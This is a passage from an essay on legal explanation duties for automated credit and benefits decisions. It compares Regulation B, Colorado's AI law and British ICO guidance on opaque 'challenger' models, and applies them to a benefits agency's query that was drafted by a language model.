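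The bureau has since cut back other parts of Regulation B. In October 2026, two organisations sued over the removal or narrowing of three long-standing protections, as Rouzer (2026) reports in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*. The outcome will matter to people who object to a lender's rule and not just to their own data. A notice may tell an applicant that address changes counted against them, but to contest that rule they also need a law that it might break.

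Other American rules focus on the data. If a report from an outside company contributes to a refusal, the lender must identify the company, according to PYMNTS's *Fed's AI Warning Puts Banks' Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026). The applicant then knows whom to ask for a correction. The article also reports a Federal Reserve warning that rent and employment records can act as proxies in unfair lending. Correcting an individual record would not fix that problem. From 1 January 2027, Colorado will require banks to disclose their use of AI in decisions that affect customers. Banks must also show customers all the data that AI used to refuse them a loan or account and let them correct inaccuracies, according to *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (Crosman, 2026). A bank could not comply by handing over only a query, because the query contains the criteria and not the customer's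 data.

The commentary on Regulation B also covers decisions in two stages. If an applicant fails the automated scoring, the reasons given must come from the score. If they pass and a loan officer then refuses them, the reasons must come from what the officer considered. This approach would work oddly for the benefits agency, because a claimant whose benefit an official stopped after a review would learn what the official had found, but not that a query about address changes had prompted the review.

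### British guidance on opaque helpers

Guidance from the ICO, Britain's data protection regulator, comes closer than any of these laws to the case of an opaque model that designs a readable rule. It recommends interpretable models wherever an organisation uses data about people's behaviour or social circumstances, because of the risk of discrimination. Organisations should use opaque models only after thoroughly considering the risks, and only with additional tools that adequately explain the results. They should also tell staff and the people affected that these tools don't fully explain the model.

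The ICO found that some banks and insurers build an opaque "challenger" model alongside the simple one they use for customers. The opaque model may help them choose which variables to include in the simple model, or combine several variables into a new one. The guidance allows this but asks the organisation to document the process. For any resulting complicated variable, the organisation must record what it represents and why it is reasonable evidence. If the opaque model's insights are used in actual decisions in any way, the organisation should hold it to the same standards of explanation as its main model.

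The benefits agency's language model does a similar job, since it chooses the variables and thresholds for a simple rule. But the ICO defines challenger models as trained on the same data as the simple model, and the language model was never given the claims. An agency could therefore argue that this part of the guidance doesn't apply and that the query is an interpretable model like any other. A critic could respond that everything in the query came from the language model, so the agency should be able to explain that model too. No one can fully do that with current methods, so this second reading would come close to banning queries written this way.

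A middle reading seems more workable. The agency would record how it obtained the query and justify each condition on its own merits. For "address_changes >= 3", it would have to state what the column measures, why frequent moves might indicate an overpayment, and what past reviews show. It could not answer any of these by saying that the model had proposed the condition. The guidance isn't law, so a claimant couldn't win a case just by showing that the agency had ignored it. But a written justification would state a reason for the rule, which the query doesn't, and the claimant could use evidence to show that the reason is wrong.
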